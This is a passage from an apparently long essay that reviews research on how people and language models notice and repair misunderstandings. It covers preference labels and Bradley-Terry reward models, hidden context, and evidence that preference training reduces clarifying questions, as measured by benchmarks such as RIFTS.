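Being able to reply doesn't help a listener who doesn't notice that anything is wrong. *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014) found that people can miss very large problems. Pairs of strangers chatted for 15 minutes by instant message about a cartoon of five famous people, looking for differences in colour between their two copies. Four times during the chat, the software connected each person for 30 seconds to someone from another pair, who was discussing a cartoon of different celebrities. The messages still appeared under the label "Partner".

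Galantucci and Roberts had described a similar mix-up to 20 students and professors, who all expected the other person to notice. After the chats, they asked participants whether some of their messages had come from a stranger, and offered $3 for the right answer. Eight of 19 thought none had, excluding one person whose answers were inconsistent. In a second study, the pairs discussed which of the celebrities they would like to spend a day with. Five of 15 missed the switches, again excluding those with inconsistent answers.

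Evidence of the switch was usually visible on the screen. Four judges who read the transcripts and knew what to look for misclassified only one of the 20 switched transcripts from the first study and four of the 20 from the second.

Some of the people who answered correctly were probably guessing. When Galantucci and Roberts ran the same chats without any switches, six of 20 people still said there had been some. In the switched chats, 26 of 40 said so, with inconsistent answers included. If about 30% of people would have suspected a trick anyway, only about half noticed the switches. The groups are small, so this estimate is rough.

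The result shows that being able to respond doesn't guarantee that people will catch a misunderstanding, though it doesn't cast doubt on the Lego experiment, in which pairs who could talk did far better than pairs who couldn't. Galantucci and Roberts suggest that listeners expect what they hear to be relevant and so explain away the parts that don't fit, and that people often avoid asking because it can be socially awkward. Very little depended on these chats, too. A stray message about the wrong celebrity wasted a few seconds, whereas a misplaced block spoiled the Lego model. If people ground only well enough for their current purposes, they should let more misunderstandings pass when they are only chatting with a stranger.

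People may also notice a problem, ask about it, and get no answer. Goddard and Gillespie (2025), in *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, studied 3,750 posts and their comments in 25 Reddit communities. They found that 58% of these discussions contained at least one attempt to start a repair, and 45% of the attempts got no reply.

The second figure is probably too high as a measure of failed repair. It comes from a language model trained on examples the researchers coded by hand. Among those examples, 66 of 355 attempts (19%) remained uncompleted. (The paper gives the total as 335, but both of its breakdowns add up to 355.) The definition of repair was also broad. It included "But why can't you?", which sounds more like a follow-up question, since the writer seems to have understood the earlier comment and wants a reason. The model labelled 17% of posts and comments as attempts to start a repair,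 far above the roughly 4% of sentences that Purver and colleagues counted in everyday conversation, though comments and sentences are different units.

Even 19% is a lot of unanswered questions, and the medium helps explain them. About 62% of the comment threads were no more than three turns long, including the original post, and many people never came back. Strangers on Reddit can ignore a question without consequences, which is harder to do in person. But anyone reading can step in. In the hand-coded examples, the original writer completed 187 repairs and somebody else completed 102. Goddard and Gillespie also point out that people may find their answer elsewhere in the discussion, so an unanswered question doesn't always mean that a misunderstanding remains.

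### Writing for people who can't reply

Clark and Krych raise an awkward case for their own argument. Reporters, novelists and scriptwriters get no immediate feedback from their readers, but readers seem to understand them. Their explanation is that professional writers have learned, through training and experience, to write and revise to avoid misunderstandings. Writers put more effort into wording, which Clark and Brennan call a formulation cost, because they can't rely on a reader to ask for clarification.

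The taped directors had none of these advantages. They were students speaking off the cuff, and though they could study the model for as long as they liked, they had little chance to polish what they said. Their builders' 39% error rate therefore shows what happens when unpractised speakers get no feedback. A technical writer who had watched dozens of people misread earlier instructions would probably do much better, but that writer would be using feedback from those earlier readers.

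It is also harder to tell whether a writer has been clear than whether a director has. Clark and Krych could compare each finished model with the original, block by block. Someone who misreads a sentence in a newspaper usually keeps reading, so neither the reader nor the reporter discovers the mistake.

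## What can a rating or comparison tell a model about intent?

An annotator who misreads a request seldom finds out, and their label looks the same as one from someone who understood it. A developer then fits a statistical model to thousands of these labels, so what the model can learn from them depends partly on its assumptions.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that a person prefers response A to response B:

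P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the chance that A is chosen is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

Because r(A) is a single number, the formula assumes that people combine length, accuracy, tone and everything else into one judgment of overall quality. That number depends only on the prompt and the response, so a response has the same score whoever reads it and whatever they need it for.

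Because the model subtracts one score from the other, only the gap between them matters. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions. So no score marks the point where a draft becomes good enough, and two terrible drafts can have the same gap as two excellent ones.

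The exponential describes how people err. They often pick the lower-scoring draft when the scores are close and seldom do when the scores are far apart. This assumption treats an annotator's disagreement with the scores as a random slip, but the annotator may have read the request differently.

Real choices can break these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A manager might do this by judging the first pair on brevity, the second on accuracy and the third on tone. No three scores can reproduce that cycle. Pukdee and colleagues proved that training then produces the scores whose predictions come closest to the real choice probabilities, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data.

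They also found that the formula fits exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from a "good" source and a "bad" source. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency among preferred responses and its frequency among rejected ones. A developer can meet this condition with synthetic data, but it may not hold when one person compares two drafts.

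### One bit at most

A choice between two drafts has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit of information, as *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) notes. A bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If you could have predicted the choice nine times out of ten, it gives you less than half a bit. A five-point rating can provide as many as 2.3 bits, but only if annotators use all five points equally often.

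The label may also have nothing to do with intent. If the annotator picks draft A because draft B has a spelling mistake in its first line, the label gives information about spelling but not about whether to cut sections.

Suppose the request "make this report shorter" leaves three things open: whether to cut sections or tighten the wording, whether to keep the appendix, and whether to write for the board or for engineers. That makes eight possible intents, and if they are equally likely, finding the right one takes three bits of information.

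Now suppose the model writes two drafts, A and B, that both cut sections, drop the appendix and address the board. A person who wants exactly that is happy with either and picks A because it reads slightly better. Someone with any of the other seven intents finds both drafts wrong but has to choose one, so they pick at random.

If the person picks A, the probability that they wanted a board version with fewer sections and no appendix rises from 12.5% to 22%, and if they pick B, it falls to zero. Either way, the other seven intents remain equally likely. On average, the choice supplies about 0.11 of the three bits. If both drafts read equally well, it supplies no information, because everyone chooses at random.

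Showing the same person the same pair a hundred times would reveal whether either draft suited them, which is 0.54 bits of information. It still wouldn't distinguish the seven other intents from one another.

One open question could identify the manager's intent. Asked what the shorter version is for, the manager might reply that the board reads ten pages at most and never looks at appendices, so whole sections have to go. Three comparisons could also identify the intent, if each paired a draft that suited half of the remaining intents with a draft that suited the other half. But someone would have to know the eight possible intents before writing those drafts, while an open question can work even when nobody has thought of them. An open question can also fail, because the manager might just repeat the request for something shorter.

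### What the form leaves out

Much of the loss in this example occurs because the form had no "neither" button. If it had, everyone with the other seven intents would have pressed it, and one label would have supplied 0.54 bits, nearly five times as much.

Some forms have a third option, but it is usually a tie, like the "About Equal" answer that *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) offered to people comparing robot movements. A tie can mean that both drafts are fine or that both are useless. Separate ratings can distinguish these cases, since an annotator can give both drafts five out of five or one out of five. A developer who then subtracts one rating from the other to get a preference loses this information, because the result is zero in both cases.

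The label also omits the reason for the choice. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model therefore has to infer which qualities mattered from patterns across similar examples, and it tends to pick up superficial patterns. If an annotator prefers a draft because it suits the board, and the draft also uses bullet points, the label fits both explanations equally well. Other examples can distinguish these explanations only if some drafts suit the board without using bullet points.

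The label also doesn't show where a fault is. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied how much this matters in a puzzle where a learner must find a hidden sequence of reasoning steps. With five steps and ten candidates for each, their measure of difficulty is on the order of 100,000 if the learner is told only whether the whole attempt is right. It falls to around 50 if the learner is told which step went wrong first, and to around 5 if the feedback also corrects that step.

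Those figures exaggerate the problem for a report. In the combination-lock puzzle, an attempt with one wrong step gets the same verdict as a hopeless one, whereas a comparison could favour the closer of two attempts. The proof also assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback doesn't mislead. Still, "the second section lost a figure" helps a writer more than "I preferred the other draft".

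An annotator may also think "it depends". For example, draft A may be better for the board and draft B for engineers. If the form allows only one answer, the annotator imagines a reader and chooses for that reader. Annotators may also want to reject the question, for instance if they think nobody should shorten a report before finding out what it is for. Letting them skip the item keeps a bad guess out of the data but leaves no record of what was unclear.

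The form of feedback can even change which response seems better. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared annotators' 1-to-7 scores for responses shown one at a time with scores for the same responses shown side by side. The two sets implied inconsistent preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to people attending to different qualities when they see a rival response. If so, a label depends partly on how the developer presented the responses.

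### Annotators as overhearers

The labelling task has two of the eight properties that Clark and Brennan use to compare media. The annotator can reread the request, and the asker could revise it before sending it. The annotator and asker don't share surroundings, see or hear each other, or communicate at the same time, and they have no turns to keep in order because the annotator never replies. Email has the same two properties, but its recipient can write back. Even so, Clark and Brennan argue that email is harder to understand than conversation because the reader has to imagine a suitable context for the sender and the message. Annotators have to do the same for a series of strangers.

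*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its early assistant InstructGPT, describes this arrangement. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers and asked them to infer what the person who wrote each prompt had wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The paper acknowledges that a labeller's reading could differ from what the user intended, since the labellers were not the users. Labellers could ground their instructions by asking the researchers questions in a shared chat room, but they had no way to ask a user what a prompt meant.

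The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This is a fairly good sign that they were applying similar standards, but it doesn't measure how often they judged the user's intent correctly. Ten people who have never heard of the board can all prefer the draft with every section intact and all be wrong about what the user wanted.

Like the overhearer in Schober and Clark's tangram experiment, annotators can't ask questions. They are arguably worse off, because the overhearer heard descriptions that two people had worked on until one of them understood, while an annotator with a single message has nothing that anyone has grounded.

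Madureira and Schlangen (2024) point out in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* that models that learn from recorded dialogue have to react to conversations they took no part in. In a small pilot, they gave three annotators 90 moments from a game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and another reconstructs it, and had them decide whether to ask for clarification. The original players had asked in half of these cases, while the annotators' rates ranged from 36% to 85%.

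The three annotators' agreement was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the original player as a fourth annotator lowered it to 0.02. Three people are too few to establish much, and a second person playing the game might have disagreed with the first just as often. Still, the pilot suggests that reading a transcript is a poor way to find out what someone in the conversation needed to ask.

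### Judging without the context

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested how much missing context changes people's judgements. They used questions such as "Is coffee good for you?", where the best answer depends on whether the asker has high blood pressure. They sampled 3,580 queries from five sets that researchers use to evaluate models, and had a language model sort them into overlapping categories. It classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective, 18% as missing essential information, and only 2% as ambiguous in the narrow sense of having two distinct meanings.

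Language models then invented follow-up questions and answers to give these queries context. Human evaluators compared pairs of responses, some with this context and some without, and gave 2,700 ratings in all. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of ratings that matched the majority for each pair, so a two-to-one vote counts as 67% agreement.

| What had the context | Agreement among human evaluators, across three pairs of models |
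|---|---|
| Nobody | 66% to 71% |
| The evaluators only | 71% to 75% |
| The evaluators and the models writing the responses | 74% to 76% |

These gains are modest, and only one of the six was statistically significant. Agreement was higher, at 77% to 83%, when one response fitted more of the stated context than the other. Evaluators with context also gave superficial reasons, such as style, 5 to 7 percentage points less often.

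In the paper's most striking result, context reversed which model human evaluators preferred. Without context, they preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the evaluators and the models had context, they preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. But when only the evaluators had context and the responses stayed the same, they still preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash, by 51% to 41%. Most of the reversal among humans therefore seems to come from GPT-4o using the context better when writing its responses. When language models acted as judges, their judgments of the unchanged responses did change with context. The askers were invented, so the experiment can't show how often human or model judges identified what a real person wanted.

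Annotators also often disagree on ordinary training data. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mostly from real users. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases where every annotator had only a slight preference or none.

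The researchers then read samples of these disagreements to find the causes, which could overlap. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. About a fifth in each dataset arose because the two responses reflected different valid readings of the prompt. Given "Pretend you are a postgresql server", for example, one response introduced itself as a database server and the other displayed a command prompt. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

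By a narrow estimate, unclear intent causes a fifth of the disagreements between annotators. The true share is probably larger, since how much detail someone wants is also part of their intent. Some of the other disagreements are matters of taste. In those cases, asking the person who made the request would reveal their preference but wouldn't show that any annotator had misunderstood.

A Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement about a pair of responses by giving both the same score. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap in reward models' scores identified the pairs that people disagreed about. Their Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority choice. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response did modestly better. The better versions reached between 0.58 and 0.65 on a measure where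 guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1.

### How reward models average over hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's labels but isn't in the reward model's input. The hidden context is the board if the manager labels the drafts, or the reader an annotator imagines if the annotator labels them.

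Their main example is an assistant that advises students on applying to college. The developer asks users whether they like seeing information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grants less often.

Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain twenty units. Showing it produces an average gain of 3.2 units per user. But 80% of the labels favor withholding it, so a Bradley-Terry model scores showing it about 1.4 points lower than withholding it. The labels record which option each user prefers, but not how much the user gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always rank options correctly by average benefit, however many comparisons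 it gets.

The reward model instead learns to rank options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of winning against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for a model with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs.

With only two options, the Borda count follows the majority. With more, it can fail to pick an option that would beat every other one head-to-head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. Suppose five annotators compare three versions of the report. Draft A cuts sections, draft B tightens every section neatly, and draft C tightens every section clumsily. Three annotators imagine the readers are a board and rank the drafts A, B, C from best to worst. The other two imagine the readers are engineers and rank them B, C, A.

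Draft A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so its average chance of winning is 60%. Draft B loses to A but beats C every time, so its average is 70% and it gets the top score. Without the clumsy draft C, A would have come first, so a draft that nobody would have picked has changed what the model learns "shorter" to mean.

The order can also depend on how the options being compared are chosen. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, trained a language model to predict the results of a simulated robot pushing a cube, using a judge that picked whichever of two outcomes was closer to what had happened. They drew most of the outcomes from the model's own predictions instead of choosing them evenly. The order that best fitted the Bradley-Terry objective then differed from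 the Borda count order in 107 of 153 situations. This task is very different from asking people about drafts, but developers also tend to compare responses that their own models produced.

Pooled comparisons can also hide groups of annotators with different preferences. Suppose half the annotators rank three drafts A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, or if all the annotators choose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify such groups, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses.

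Hidden context can also come from the developer's instructions. For the HH-RLHF dataset, developers asked annotators to judge some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, compared with 25% for one trained on both sets without information about which instruction applied. Predicting a range of scores and using a low value from that range reduced the 25% to 13%, with little loss in judging helpfulness.

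Their theory also suggests that annotators could gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters sometimes can under the Borda count. A low-income student who understood this might rank the grant information above advice they found more useful, to offset the votes against it.

### Comparisons, corrections and instructions as choices

Comparisons are only one way in which people reveal what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put many of them into a single framework by treating each as a choice from a set of options. The robot has to work out what else the person could have done, and what each option would mean for its own behaviour. (Jeon and colleagues call this last step "grounding", which is yet another use of the word.)

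The framework assumes that people are more likely to choose options with better results. The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × r), where r is the value of the behaviour it leads to and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

| What the person does | What they chose from | What the robot can infer |
|---|---|---|
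| Picks one of two routes | The two routes on offer | This route is probably better than that one |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The adjusted route is probably better than other adjustments |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they could have given | Routes that fit it are probably better than routes that fit the alternatives |

Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns something about the rug but nothing about the goal. If the person demonstrates a route, the robot can also learn that reaching the goal matters, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

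A choice from a larger set of options can carry more information. A choice between two drafts provides at most one bit, but a choice among a thousand equally likely instructions could provide almost ten. The options a person didn't choose also help show what they meant. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. When the manager writes "no, I meant the wording", the colleague can reason the same way about what else the manager could have objected to but didn't.

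The type of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. A person who switches a robot off when they could have nudged it has probably seen something that a nudge wouldn't fix. An annotator who can give only one type of feedback can't send this signal.

A weakness of the framework is that the robot usually has to guess the set of options. If it assumes that the manager considered an alternative that never crossed their mind, it will read too much into what they said. This is less of a problem when the manager compares two drafts, because both are on the screen. The framework also assumes that the person already has a goal and chooses more or less well in pursuit of it, which doesn't describe a manager who hasn't yet decided whether to keep the appendix.

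### The case for labels

Developers have good reasons for using preference labels despite the problems described so far. People find comparisons easy. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) points out that it is natural to prefer one film to another but odd to say "I like this film 0.4 much". It adds that relative judgements tend to be more consistent over time. The robot users in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* found comparisons with an "About Equal" option slightly but consistently easier than marking a scale.

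Comparisons also don't require people to explain their preferences. Many people can tell which of two paragraphs reads better but not why, and they may give a wrong reason if pressed. A label also records a reaction to an actual draft, so it can reflect a preference that someone formed only on seeing the draft and that no opening question could have uncovered. For example, a manager who says in advance that the wording needs tightening may see the result and realise that ten pages with fewer sections would have been better.

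Labels are quick to collect in bulk. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. Those comparisons overlap heavily, since ranking A above B and B above C implies that A ranks above C. Even so, a full ranking of nine responses can carry up to about 18 bits, far more than one comparison and more than many answers to an open question.

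Comparisons are also easy to combine. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) cites a proof that counting each item's wins will very probably identify the best items, given enough random comparisons. Choosing each new pair based on the results so far takes far fewer comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues found that learning is also more efficient when people have clear preferences within each pair and when the comparisons connect the responses well. If annotators pick the better draft only 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 will be right about 98% of the time.

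More detail in each label doesn't always help. *When Less Is More* (2025) found that asking only which option someone prefers can recover a ranking more accurately than also asking whether the preference is strong or slight.

Some hidden context is also harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if it acts like random noise, affecting every response independently and in the same way, Bradley-Terry still ranks responses correctly by average benefit. Shi and colleagues found that a method given the judge's rule could learn from the same comparisons that had misled Bradley-Terry, with almost none of the distortion. Developers rarely know an annotator's rule that exactly, but the result shows that some of the error blamed on labels comes from the formula developers fit to them.

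So labels are a good way to learn what people usually want. From enough comparisons, a model could learn that most people who ask for a shorter report want to keep its findings, and that few want every other page deleted. A colleague relies on similar general knowledge before she asks anything. But averaging removes only the mistakes that annotators make independently. If none of the 101 annotators knows about the board, adding a million more who don't know will only give a more precise estimate of what people guess without that fact.

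In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, a robot could choose what kind of feedback to request next. Demonstrations were most informative early on, when the robot knew little about its goal, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The same order would suit the report, with the manager first explaining what the board needs and then choosing between two ten-page drafts.

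## Does preference training teach models to guess instead of ask?

Annotators usually compare two attempts at a task, but one of the responses can also be a question. Suppose a manager writes "make this report shorter" and an annotator compares two responses. One is a ten-page draft that is missing three sections. The other asks, "Should I cut whole sections, or just tighten the wording?" The question may help the manager more, but only after the manager answers it, and the annotator has to choose before then.

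An invented example shows how this could mislead a model. In it, 60% of managers who send this message want sections cut, and the rest want tighter wording. The manager gets 10 points from the right kind of draft and 2 from the wrong kind, and loses 1 by having to answer a question. Cutting sections straight away gives the manager 6.8 points on average, while asking first gives 9. But an annotator who judges only what is on the screen gives the draft with sections cut 10 points if they imagine a board reading it and 2 if they imagine engineers. They give the question 0 because it hasn't produced a report yet. The annotator prefers the draft in both cases, so a reward model trained on such choices learns to score questions below answers.

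In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that preference training is why models so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini each settled on one meaning of "football". An annotator rating a clarifying question can try to imagine the rest of the conversation, but has to guess what the user would reply and whether the model would make good use of it.

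Their experiments support part of this. They used a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences to rank clarifying questions, then trained three models on its rankings. The models' scores for reaching the answers users wanted changed by +2.4, −0.6 and +0.7 points, whereas training on labels given after the user's next turn raised all three scores by at least 5 points. So single-turn judges seem to be poor at telling useful questions from useless ones. The comparison doesn't show whether they prefer answers to questions, because the reward model only ranked questions against each other.

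### Writing the expert's next message

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect in what models write. They counted three "grounding acts": clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and acknowledgements such as "I see". They mention a test for telling the two kinds of question apart, which is to put "O.K." in front. If the result sounds natural, as in "O.K., are you happy about the new position?", it is a follow-up question. If it sounds awkward, as in "O.K., do you mean the other one?", it is probably a clarifying question.

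The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections of typed chats. In one, crowdworkers gave each other emotional support. In another, teachers gave one-to-one English lessons, and in the third, one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. Before each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point, with a short instruction such as to role-play a therapist, and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the acts in both the human and model messages, and its labels matched the researchers' own fairly well.

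On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain a grounding act. The supporters asked a clarifying question in 3.1% of their turns and the persuaders in 0.3%, while GPT-3.5 never asked one in either setting. In the lessons, the teachers asked one in 3.8% of their turns and GPT-3.5 in 0.6%.

The average covers a wide range, though. In the lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11.6% of turns, almost as often as the teachers (12.0%). The 77.5% also seems a little high, since the nine comparisons in the paper's table (three acts in three settings) average about 73%.

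Much of the gap also has little to do with guessing. The researchers read 160 emotional-support turns in which the person had used a grounding act and the model hadn't. Among the lapses they could classify, 44% were missing acknowledgements, 39% were missing follow-up questions, and only 17% were missing clarifying questions. A supporter who leaves out an acknowledgement such as "that can be awkward" may seem cold, but hasn't misunderstood what the other person wanted.

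### What changed during training

A comparison between GPT-3.5 and people can't show which stage of training caused the gap, because OpenAI hasn't released the model's intermediate versions. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Mistral 7B. They started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example responses, on UltraChat, a collection of conversations. They then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset. At each stage they saved ten versions and had each one write the supporters' messages again.

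They measured agreement, meaning how far the model's grounding acts fell on the same turns as the human supporter's (as before, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement showed no trend during SFT. During DPO it fell as training went on, with a correlation of −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifying questions, or −0.79 on average. (A correlation of −1 would be a perfectly straight decline.)

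They also tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human preferences, some with DPO and others with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF. The table gives the share of turns containing each act, with agreement in brackets.

| | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% (0.36) | 12.9% (0.30) | 3.1% (0.48) |
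| Mistral after SFT | 20.0% (0.18) | 12.1% (0.27) | 0.5% (0.12) |
| Mistral after SFT and DPO | 16.0% (0.15) | 19.1% (0.19) | 0.9% (0.10) |
| Llama before either | 15.6% (0.18) | 15.3% (0.23) | 3.0% (0.14) |
| Llama after SFT | 15.2% (0.19) | 16.7% (0.29) | 2.2% (0.14) |
| Llama after SFT and DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 16.1% (0.18) | 2.1% (0.05) |
| Llama after SFT and PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 14.1% (0.20) | 2.6% (0.07) |

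The human agreement figures come from a separate test in which pairs of therapists and counsellors wrote the next message for the same 50 conversations. They often disagreed about when to ask, so a model that responds differently from the original supporter hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The 0.48 figure for clarifying questions is based on only four cases.

Preference training lowered agreement in every comparison with the SFT versions. Its effect on the frequency of grounding acts was less consistent. Follow-up questions became rarer each time, but Mistral produced more acknowledgements and about twice as many clarifying questions after DPO, and Llama asked more clarifying questions after PPO. The paper reports a general decline in grounding acts, which holds for the Llama models on average, but Mistral's three rates total 36% after DPO, up from 33%. The paper's tables give clearer evidence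 that preference training worsened the timing of clarifying questions than that it made them rarer.

Even the timing result is uncertain for clarifying questions, because Mistral asked so few that the margins of error on its two agreement figures are larger than the figures themselves. The downward trend across ten versions is better evidence, though all ten came from a single training run, so neighbouring versions probably resembled each other. The researchers also started DPO from the SFT version that had agreed best with people, so some of its lead may have been due to chance and would have disappeared with any further training.

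The preference data is a more direct clue. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. Preferred responses were therefore about a quarter less likely to contain a question, which is the direction the single-turn explanation predicts. But the count included every kind of question, so "Would you like more detail?" at the end of an answer counted as much as a question about what the user meant. The difference also doesn't show whether the questions caused those responses to be rejected or whether weaker responses tended to contain more questions.

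### Telling a model to ask

If training has only made models ask less often, an instruction to ask might be enough to reverse that. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to respond like a trained therapist, asking clarifying and follow-up questions and acknowledging what people said, without overdoing it. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of turns to 42%, well above the supporters' 28%. Clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.2%, still below the human rate, and the model asked them at the same points as people slightly less often than chance would predict.

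The researchers conclude that the prompt brought little improvement in agreement. That seems to understate the gain for follow-up questions, where agreement more than doubled from 0.12 to 0.26, the highest of any model they tested. The prompt made GPT-3.5 ask more often and improved the timing of its follow-up questions somewhat, but it didn't help the model recognize when it had misunderstood someone.

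Later papers report similar problems. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a prompted model overused both clarifying questions and lists of alternative answers on a set of factual questions, some of them ambiguous. It still answered directly more often when the question was clear, so it could distinguish clear questions from ambiguous ones to some extent. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) found that some prompts made models more efficient and others made them better at working out what the user wanted.

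### What happens in real conversations

In the experiments so far, the model's replies did not affect how the human conversation continued. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs of people talking with the model itself. It used 55,344 conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI models in exchange for sharing their chats, and 13,100 from Bing Chat, a Microsoft service that also ran on OpenAI models. For comparison, it used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns.

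The models asked a clarifying question in 2% of their turns, as did the human assistants in MultiWOZ. The models' users asked one in 6% of their turns. The paper's summary says models are three times less likely than humans to clarify, but the humans in that comparison are the users.

Two percent isn't unusual for people working together either. In *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded 18 pairs of strangers solving puzzles together in the unfamiliar world of the video game Portal 2. A model labelled 532 of about 24,500 utterances, or roughly 2%, as requests for clarification. The model often disagreed with the human annotators, so the figure is rough, but it isn't far from the 3% to 4% of sentences that Purver and colleagues found to be clarification requests in British conversation.

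How often a model should ask depends on how often it would otherwise get things wrong. In WildChat and Bing Chat logs, about 23% of user turns corrected the assistant or reworded a failed request, compared with 7% when the assistant was human. The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, because booking a train leaves less room for misunderstanding than writing a story. Still, if users have to correct or reword that often, a 2% rate of clarifying questions is probably too low.

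The 23% is the sum of two figures that the paper seems to have swapped: 5% for rewording and 18% for correction. The paper also reports that users restarted 10.7% of sessions by repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour, and that this is higher than the correction rate. It can't be higher than 18%, so the 5% is probably for correction and the 18% for rewording.

Users were also more likely to try to fix something if they had done so in their previous turn. In WildChat, the chance of such an attempt was 12% at the outset and 30% right after another attempt. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. An early misunderstanding may well cause later ones, for example because a wrong draft stays in the conversation and the model keeps building on it. But some requests are harder than others, and some users are harder to please, which would produce the same pattern even if no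 failure caused another.

Instead of asking, the models in the logs often gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. They did this in 45% of their turns, while human assistants did it in only 5%. A model given the manager's report might cut three sections, add a paragraph on how to tighten the rest, and offer a one-page summary. This is partly a way of covering several readings at once, and the researchers class it as an attempt to deal with ambiguity. A single-turn judge can reward it because all the alternatives are on the screen, but the manager has to read them all to find the useful one.

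### A test built from other people's trouble

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues then built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat, to test whether models ask when they should. To select the messages, they trained a model, the forecaster, to predict from a user's message alone what that user would do in their next turn. They kept messages for which the forecaster was correct and most confident, and sorted them into four groups.

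| What the user was likely to do next | Example | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Build on the answer | A request to name a technical blog | A follow-up question |
| Fix a failure | "I need to remove a heart" | A clarifying question |
| Clear up an ambiguity | "What causes tailbone pain?" | A clarifying question |
| None of these | A request to convert one data type to another | Neither kind of question |

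Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, while choosing at random would score 33%. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and about 2% of the time when one was. They scored below random only because choosing at random would often mean asking a question. In the test portion, 139 of the 578 messages needed no question, so a model that never asked one would score 24%, close to the average for these models.

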